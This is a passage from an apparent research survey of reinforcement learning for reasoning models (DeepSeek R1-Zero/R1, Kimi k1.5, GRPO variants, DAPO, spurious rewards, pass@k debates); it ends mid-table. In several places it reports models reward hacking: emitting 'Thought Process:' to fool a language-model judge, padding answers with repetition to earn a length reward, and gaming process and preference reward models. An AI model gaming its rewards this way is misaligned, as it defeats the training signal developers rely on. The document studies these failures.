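DeepSeek looked for signs of self-checking by counting ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three people drew up the list. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, but the answers also grew many times longer, which could account for much of the increase. The list also includes "but" and "however", which people often use without checking anything.

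At least one habit, the use of "wait", appeared late and fairly suddenly, and is harder to explain by length alone. The word was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

The best-known example of R1-Zero's self-checking comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

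$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \qquad a > 1$$

The model squares the equation twice to remove the roots and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Some lines later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again.

DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for the researchers as well as the model. Rechecking made sense at this point because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. The four roots of the new equation add up to zero, but only one of them, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$, solves the original problem. The published excerpt ends while the model is repeating its first steps, so it is evidence that the model had started to recheck its work, but not that the recheck led to the right answer.

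### How R1 differs from R1-Zero

R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed Chinese and English, and after its reasoning it gave only the bare answer. DeepSeek built R1 to be a usable product, starting again from the same base model and adding four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand long chains of thought, which it calls cold-start data. R1-Zero wrote chains for this, and DeepSeek kept readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.
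2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all 800,000.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of requests. Reasoning problems still had rule-based rewards, but for general requests, reward models trained on ranked responses judged helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

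*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
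| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The additional training stages raised R1's AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's, and R1 did worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, identifies two motives for the cold-start data, readability and the hope of better performance. For mathematics, the table supports only the readability motive. Fine-tuning on the rewritten chains left the model well behind R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference. The additional stages helped with programming, and they helped a great deal with following instructions and writing responses that people like.

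R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards alone, though people often mistakenly credit R1 with this. R1's chains of thought sound like someone thinking aloud, and DeepSeek attributes these vivid reasoning patterns mainly to its own engineering. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, but DeepSeek chose "I" for R1 because users find it more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should.

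### DeepSeek's failed trials of process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek knew the alternatives to outcome rewards well. The paper's list of contributions credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with first demonstrating that outcome rewards lead to long chains of thought. Wang was also first author of *Math-Shepherd*, which found in 2023 that process rewards worked slightly better than outcome rewards.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning process rewards. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a reward model that scores steps encourages reward hacking, so it has to be retrained as the solver changes, which adds computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers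 or guiding a search, as Lightman et al. and Snell et al. had, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the added computation and complexity.

DeepSeek's trial of tree search closely followed the method used for Go. DeepSeek prompted the language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that the search could branch at each step. It used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, to search for answers to the training questions. It then trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle.

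DeepSeek's search had two problems. First, text can continue in far more ways than a game has legal moves, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, a value model guides every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged partial solutions accurately. AlphaGo had depended on a value model that kept improving. DeepSeek concluded that search could help a finished model answer questions if a good value model was already available, but that getting a language model to improve repeatedly through its own search remained unsolved.

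DeepSeek adds that its failures do not mean these methods cannot produce good reasoning models. That caution is justified, since DeepSeek gives reasons for the failures but doesn't report scores or how much computation the trials used. It places the trials early in R1's development, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that it doesn't give their timing relative to R1-Zero. The timing matters because a cursory trial abandoned once something simpler worked would be much weaker evidence against these methods than a long one that failed on its own.

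### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot's team reached a similar design by a somewhat different argument. A tree search keeps partial solutions and judgements about them, all of which can be written as text. The team therefore reasoned that a model with enough room to write could learn to do something like a search within a single chain of thought, by trying an idea, judging it and going back. The number of tokens would then limit how much it could search, so the team extended the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once, to 128,000 tokens.

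Before reinforcement learning, the Kimi team fine-tuned k1.5 on a small set of long chains of thought, which they had produced by careful prompting and then checked. The chains demonstrated planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration. This fine-tuning gave k1.5 examples of the behaviour that R1-Zero developed without any.

Its algorithm is a form of mirror descent. In each round, the aim is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from the model as it stood at the start of the round, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a group of $k$ answers, the direction of the update is

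$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group. The first term is the policy-gradient rule with the group average as its baseline, and the second restrains the model from changing too much in one round. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but otherwise the two algorithms treat the group in the same way.

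*Kimi k1.5* also argues against using a value model. Suppose that, partway through a solution, a language model could take either a correct step or a mistaken one. An accurate value model would rate the mistaken step lower, so training would discourage it. But if the language model makes the mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, it has produced an example of recovery, which is what a long chain needs. A reward for the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including the mistake and its correction, so the crude credit assignment that looked like a weakness of outcome rewards might help a model learn to correct itself. The team offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it by training with a value model.

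Moonshot treated length very differently from DeepSeek. Its model's answers grew so much during training that the team described it as overthinking, and it added a reward for brevity. Within a group of answers to the same question, let

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}_i - \text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max} - \text{len}_{\min}}$$

where $\text{len}_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\text{len}_{\min}$ and $\text{len}_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest in the group. A correct answer gets $\lambda_i$ and a wrong one gets $\lambda_i$ or zero, whichever is lower. Suppose the answers range from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. A correct answer then gets +0.5 if it has 2,000 tokens, 0 if it has 5,000 and −0.5 if it has 8,000. A short wrong answer gets nothing and a long one loses up to 0.5. The team multiplied this by a weight before adding it to the main reward. Because the penalty slowed learning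 at the start, the team switched it on only after a period of ordinary training.

In a separate study of a mid-sized model, accuracy and response length rose together, and length rose faster on harder tests. The team also compared its algorithm with ReST, which trains only on the best answers. The team's algorithm also pushes the model away from wrong answers, and it needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. This supports what Luong and colleagues had suspected in 2024.

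Moonshot did more than DeepSeek to guard against lucky guesses. It excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and dropped any question that the model could guess correctly within eight tries without reasoning. Because mathematical answers can be written in several equivalent forms, Moonshot trained a network to decide whether an answer matched the reference. A version that reasoned before deciding was right in 98.5% of spot checks, compared with 84.4% for one that only gave a score.

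| | R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long examples before reinforcement learning | None | A small set |
| Reward | Final answer and format | Final answer, later with a length penalty |
| Checker for mathematics | Fixed rule | Trained network with the reference answer |
| Baseline | Group average | Group average |
| Value model, process rewards or tree search | None | None |
| AIME 2024, one answer | 77.9% | 77.5% |

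The two papers came out on the same day, so neither team could have followed the other's paper. They still agreed on the reward and on which components to leave out, which is good evidence that the recipe did not depend on some detail of DeepSeek's setup. But both teams already knew from o1, which *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* credits with pioneering the approach the year before, that some form of reinforcement learning worked and what the resulting chains of thought looked like.

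### The four claims against this evidence

R1-Zero is the best evidence that a model can learn long reasoning by reinforcement learning and not by imitating solutions, at least after pretraining. Kimi k1.5 doesn't settle this because it was first trained on warm-up examples. The web data for DeepSeek's base model included answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model could have picked up long reasoning from them. But it can't have learned from o1's published chains, because the data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek also reports large gains in a control run on a model that predates o1. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports an outside researcher's view that the evidence for very high performance from pure reinforcement learning was by then fairly clear.

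One clear success is enough to show that a reward for the final answer can suffice, and R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 provide two. R1-Zero's format reward doesn't undermine this, because it didn't depend on whether any reasoning step was sound. Neither team trained the same model with both kinds of reward, so these results don't show whether process rewards would have worked better. They also apply only to tasks where a program, or a network given the reference answer, can check the model's answer. For general requests, DeepSeek went back to reward models trained on preferences and had to keep that part of the training short.

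Both models also reasoned in a single chain, with no outside program deciding when to branch or backtrack. This refutes the argument that a model writing one token after another could never recover from its mistakes. Other uses of test-time compute can still help, since a majority vote raised R1-Zero's AIME score by almost nine points.

The evidence that R1-Zero improved with more training is stronger than the evidence that it improved with more thinking time. Its accuracy clearly rose during training, but its answers also grew longer, which makes the effect of thinking time hard to isolate. A better model might write more even if the extra text isn't why it succeeds. The jump after step 8,200 suggests that allowing longer answers helped, at least for answers that had been hitting the length limit. Measuring the effect of thinking time would require varying only how long a finished model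 thinks.

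## 2025: what made the training work when earlier attempts had not

DeepSeek's reward was almost the same as the one Luong and colleagues had used a year earlier, so the reward alone can't explain why R1-Zero learned to reason at length when earlier models did not. Researchers tested the other differences during 2025, and the best-supported explanation is the base model. By 2024, base models could solve hard problems often enough for the reward to reinforce correct solutions, and their answers already contained some self-checking. Longer answers and better-tuned algorithms then made the gains much larger.

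### How often the model must already succeed

With $k = 16$, the pass@k formula gives the chance that a group of answers contains at least one correct one. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step, which gives these figures:

| Chance of success per answer | Groups with at least one correct answer | Questions per step with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 56% | 18 |
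| 15.6% | 93% | 30 |

The last row uses DeepSeek-V3-Base's AIME score before training. In practice, a model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, which makes the figures less favourable. If a model had a 31.2% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, its average would still be 15.6%, but only half of the groups would contain a correct answer.

A weak model can still learn from easier questions, as models did in the earlier trials. But when a problem takes only three lines of arithmetic, checking and backtracking seldom change the result, so training has little long reasoning to reinforce. Most of the models in those trials were probably too weak for the problems where long reasoning helps.

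### DeepSeek's small models

DeepSeek first tried its method on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains. It concluded that the success of reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

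DeepSeek also reports success with a model as small as the one in the first of those failures. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for about 10,000 updates. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than Qwen2-Math-7B, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so the model could not have learned long reasoning from o1's output.

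The two results are compatible if something besides size also held the first models back. The failures came early in the project, when DeepSeek may have been using shorter runs or a less developed method. Qwen2-Math-7B was also a specialised mathematics model. DeepSeek doesn't name the 7-billion-parameter model that failed or give the length of its run, so outsiders can't tell which difference mattered. It also doesn't give Qwen2-Math-7B's score before reinforcement learning, only the score of the instruction-tuned version.

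Larger models still gained far more. A similar run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0%, and R1-Zero reached 77.9%. But when DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on text written with the help of R1's training pipeline, it scored 72.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned the same way scored 55.5%. Small models could therefore use long chains of thought quite well once they had examples to imitate. Their main difficulty seems to have been finding them through trial and error.

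### Habits the model already has

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why some models discover these chains more easily than others. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is $(30-25+3)\times 4$.

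Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

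To test whether these habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama did as well as Qwen, even when every example solution had a wrong answer, so the examples had to show the habits but didn't have to be correct. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30 to 35%. This is good evidence against the idea that earlier models only lacked room to write.

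Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on web mathematics filtered to contain more of these habits, which is closer to how a base model would normally acquire them. Still, Countdown rewards trying combinations and rejecting failures more directly than most mathematics does, so backtracking may matter less on other tasks.

DeepSeek-V3-Base also had some of these habits before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave it 500 questions from MATH and found that it reconsidered its work in a fair number of answers. In one, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero's "aha moment" was therefore an existing behaviour that training made more common.

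Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained self-reflection. Self-reflection may still have helped, because a model may do more of it on questions it is less likely to get right.

They also found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, but improved it much more after the model had extra pretraining on mathematics. Together with the Countdown experiments, this makes pretraining text one of the best-supported parts of the explanation. The useful text may not have needed to come from other AI models, since the run on Qwen2-Math-7B worked without any text from o1.

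### Gains that only undid damage from the prompt

Many researchers who tried to reproduce R1-Zero in early 2025 used Qwen2.5 models and saw impressive gains. Liu and colleagues showed that some of these gains were misleading.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks when the prompt contained only the question, but 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to about 40% with either prompt. Someone who started with the template would have reported a gain of about 32 points, but about 25 of those points only reversed the drop caused by the template.

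Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the models had already received something like supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, usually failed to answer a question without the template and did better with it, so this problem does not explain R1-Zero's gains.

### What makes the chains grow

When GRPO made answers longer, many people took the extra length as a sign that the model was learning to think. Liu and colleagues found another cause in the algorithm. In the original version of GRPO, the update from each answer is divided by the answer's length. Leaving out the clipping, answer $i$ contributes

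$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where $A_i$ is its advantage and $|y_i|$ is its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58. If one has 500 tokens, each token gets a weight of −0.00116. If the other has 5,000, each gets −0.000116. The algorithm therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model can drift towards failing at greater length. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

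Liu and colleagues removed this division, and also the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but only the original GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

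The growth in length was therefore partly useful and partly an artefact. It is uncertain how much the artefact affected R1-Zero, because the formula DeepSeek published for R1 does not divide by length. Five open-source implementations of PPO did divide by length, although the original algorithm does not.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found that growth in chain length could also make a training run fail. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long chains from another reasoning model, then gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The chains grew until many hit the 16,000-token limit before finishing, and accuracy fell.

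Training was more stable when the reward also depended on length. The reward favoured shorter correct answers and penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, to encourage longer thinking when the model was likely to fail. With enough training, the model increased its reward by padding its answers to hard questions with repetition. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced this padding.

Yeo and colleagues also varied the length limit while keeping the number of training samples fixed. A limit of 8,000 tokens worked better than either 4,000 or 16,000. They concluded that a model needs more training before it can make full use of a longer limit. Allowing long answers in 2022 would probably not have been enough on its own.

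One of their results suggests another reason the earlier trials stalled. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by more than three points if the model had first learned from long chains of thought, but hardly at all if it had learned from short ones. Luong and colleagues, and Havrilla and colleagues in many of their runs, had started with supervised fine-tuning on short solutions. This was meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, but it may have made the model less likely to develop long reasoning.

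Other researchers found that rewarding correct answers alone often failed to produce this behaviour in small models. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that such a reward led to backtracking and similar behaviour in only one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, and not in the same model on programming problems. When they added a small reward for writing more intermediate steps, the behaviour appeared across several model families. DeepSeek had not needed the added reward, but its base model was far larger.

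### Better-tuned algorithms and simple rewards

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong measured how much the details of the algorithm mattered. In *DAPO* (2025), they describe starting from Qwen2.5-32B, the model on which DeepSeek had reached 47%. Their first run with ordinary GRPO reached only 30% on the 2024 AIME. They then made five changes, one after another:

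| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that run past the length limit | 36% |
| Allow larger increases in token probabilities | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the answer's length | 42% |
| Use only questions with both right and wrong answers | 50% |

The second change addressed a loss of variety in the model's answers. With the usual clipping limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the clip takes effect, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. Common tokens therefore displace rare ones, and the model's answers to a question soon become nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28, still far below the 10 used for R1.

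The last change brought the largest gain. The program kept sampling until it had a full batch of questions that the model had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so the model could learn from every question in the batch. Each gain depends partly on the order in which the team made the changes, but 20 points in total is a large difference for the same base model. The final version also needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

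These details probably explain some of the failed attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, but they can't be the main reason for the delay. The ordinary version rose from almost 0% to 30%, well above GPT-4o's 9.3%, and a researcher who got that result in 2023 would have noticed it.

The number of updates alone explains even less, because more training helps mainly when the model can still learn something from the problems. Luong and colleagues had made about 140,000 small updates without seeing long reasoning, whereas Qwen's behaviour on Countdown changed after about 30 steps. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on the AIME in 27 hours on eight chips. That score is noisy, since it represents 13 of 30 problems, but it is about twice what DeepSeek had achieved with the older Qwen2-Math-7B.

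Rule-based rewards made long training safer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject some correct answers but very rarely accept wrong ones. When researchers deliberately reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are much worse. In one run with a language model as judge, 94% of the answers became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

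A fixed rule for checking answers is useful because it is hard to exploit, even if it makes mistakes. But it wasn't what earlier attempts had lacked, since Zelikman and colleagues had already checked answers against a key in 2022.

### Improvement from random rewards

A strange result in 2025 raised the question of whether the reward mattered at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the model's score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

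In theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the basic policy-gradient update averages zero. Rulin Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping makes the average update nonzero and pushes the model towards what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code, which works well for it, and training on random rewards made it do so more often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports part of this account, finding that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

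*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test problems during pretraining. When the model trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers improved it steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that the problems it used for training were not among Qwen's listed sources, but that doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test problems. The paper also notes that Alibaba had acknowledged possible contamination from MATH.

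The effect also depends on the model and the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) confirms that random rewards can sometimes improve a model by reinforcing useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. Two versions of the open model OLMo-2 changed by different amounts even when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The effect of training on strings of random tokens also depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first.

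Random rewards are therefore useful as a control, though not as a substitute for correct ones. A Qwen model's 20-point gain on MATH is weak evidence that a new training method works, unless random rewards produce a much smaller gain. This objection applies less to DeepSeek's main results, because R1 and the trained Qwen2-Math-7B also did well on the 2025 AIME.

### "Why was this not trained in 2022?"

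In early 2025, people on an online forum debated why progress had been so slow. One participant thought that using reinforcement learning to train chain-of-thought reasoning was an obvious idea to anyone who knew about reinforcement learning from human feedback and had seen models improve when told to think step by step. People had discussed it many times in 2022 and 2023. The participant asked why OpenAI had not built it into GPT-4, and why Google DeepMind or a well-funded start-up had not done it first, and guessed that the obvious approach didn't work without some unknown trick.

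Another participant replied that even simple ideas take a lot of work in machine learning. When a run fails, researchers often can't tell whether the idea is wrong or their program has a subtle bug. According to a separate forum essay, the problem was instead that earlier models made too many errors per step to reach correct answers, so there was nothing to reinforce.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that no elaborate trick was needed. The cost of the final training run probably wasn't the obstacle either, since R1-Zero's was only about $202,000. The reply about engineering fits the 20-point gap between ordinary GRPO and the tuned version, and the hundreds of failed experiments that OpenAI's researchers remembered. The essay's explanation fits the group calculation and the failure of DeepSeek's first small models.

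The lack of a suitable base model may be enough to explain why earlier attempts failed for most researchers outside the large companies. It is less convincing for OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 solved about half of the problems in MATH, so it could certainly have produced correct answers to reinforce on problems harder than those in GSM8K. OpenAI may have had a strong enough model a year or more before it announced o1, and spent much of that time working out how to train it. Testing this would require running the 2025 recipe, with its long answers and tuned algorithm, on a base model from 2022 or early 2023, which none of these experiments did.

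## 2025 to 2026: does the training add ability or bring out what the model already had

Reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that the model gained in pretraining. On this view, which researchers call elicitation or sharpening, R1-Zero's base model already wrote good long solutions occasionally, and training made them common. The opposing view is that training can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

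Both sides agree that training raises accuracy on a single try, but they disagree about what happens with many tries. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited tries any base model would eventually write any proof. Researchers therefore give the base model and the trained model the same limited number of tries, usually between a hundred and a few thousand per problem. If the base model catches up, that is evidence that training brought out ability the model already had. If the trained model still solves problems that the base model misses, and its reasoning is sound, that is evidence that training added ability.

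DeepSeek had seen an early sign of elicitation in 2024, when training its mathematics model improved majority voting but not pass@k.

### How accuracy can rise while fewer problems get solved

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A on 50% of its tries and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% and B on 0.1%.

| Tries per problem | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
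|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | over 99% | 61% |

Training could have this effect because a group of 16 answers to A nearly always includes both right and wrong ones, while only 28% of the groups for B include a correct answer. Most updates therefore favour whatever method works on A. If B needs a different method, the model tries that method less and less.

### Base models overtake trained ones

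Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested many pairs of models this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained on correct answers. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others, including the 2024 AIME.

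The trained models led at first, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. DAPO's model eventually fell behind its base model on the AIME too, despite a large early lead. The results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

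The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and measured it as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
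|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. By the end, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones, so some of the loss may come from overfitting to a small training set. But pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, which overfitting would not explain.

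Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but distillation did not. A Qwen model trained on R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning methods of the time left a model within the limits of its base model.

### Similar gains without any training

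If reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model already does, a better way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They aimed to draw each answer $y$ to question $x$ with a probability proportional to a power of the base model's own probability:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

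With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Low temperature, a common setting, also favours probable text, but it sharpens the probabilities for each token separately, without accounting for the text likely to follow it.

No program can calculate these probabilities exactly, because it would have to sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du used a standard approximation. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version without using an answer key, with odds that depend on the probability the base model assigns to each.

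These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH, 500 problems | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH, power sampling recovered 25 of the 29 points that reinforcement learning added, and lowering the temperature alone recovered 19. Power sampling also kept the variety that training tends to remove, so it beat the trained model whenever both had more than one try. It needed about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

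This is good evidence that some published gains are mostly sharpening, but it is much weaker evidence about R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-Math belongs to the family that also improved with random rewards, so its existing ability is easy to bring out. The trained model's answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, so it had not learned to reason at length. The experiment also didn't test whether sampling alone could reproduce R1-Zero's gains on the AIME.

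### Lucky guesses

The most obvious objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes answer them without reasoning, and the base model still caught up on the rest. They also read the chains of thought behind rare correct answers and found that the base model had written at least one sound solution to five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge clearly. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

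Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) graded the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared DAPO's model with its base, Qwen2.5-32B, and counted a problem as solved only if at least one answer was correct and had a sound chain of thought. A smaller reasoning model graded each chain several times.

The base model caught up when they counted only answers, as Yue and colleagues had found. But when they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 tries. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which is newer than the base model. The two models differed little on two easier sets, where the base model soon wrote sound solutions too, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

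Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should favour sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while faulty ones do so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so a sound chain does 0.3 better than average and a faulty one 0.3 worse. Training therefore makes sound chains more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

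Their measurements show that guesses had inflated the base model's AIME scores. I would not rely much on the exact size of the gap, because the grader had to judge completeness as well as correctness, and DeepSeek had trained it on R1's long chains of thought. It may have marked down terse solutions that a mathematician would accept.

### Longer training

Nvidia's ProRL (2025) raised a different objection, that earlier runs may have stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem for a model to discover anything. Nvidia's researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's chains and trained it for much longer. To keep its answers varied, they used several of DAPO's changes and periodically reset the reference model, as DeepSeek had done. They reported that the model's reasoning had expanded beyond its base model's.

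Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then checked ProRL's released models question by question. Four of ProRL's own authors took part. Wu and colleagues used far larger budgets than Yue and colleagues had, with thousands of tries per question. These are the results for the second ProRL model:

| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
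| Only the trained model | 48 |
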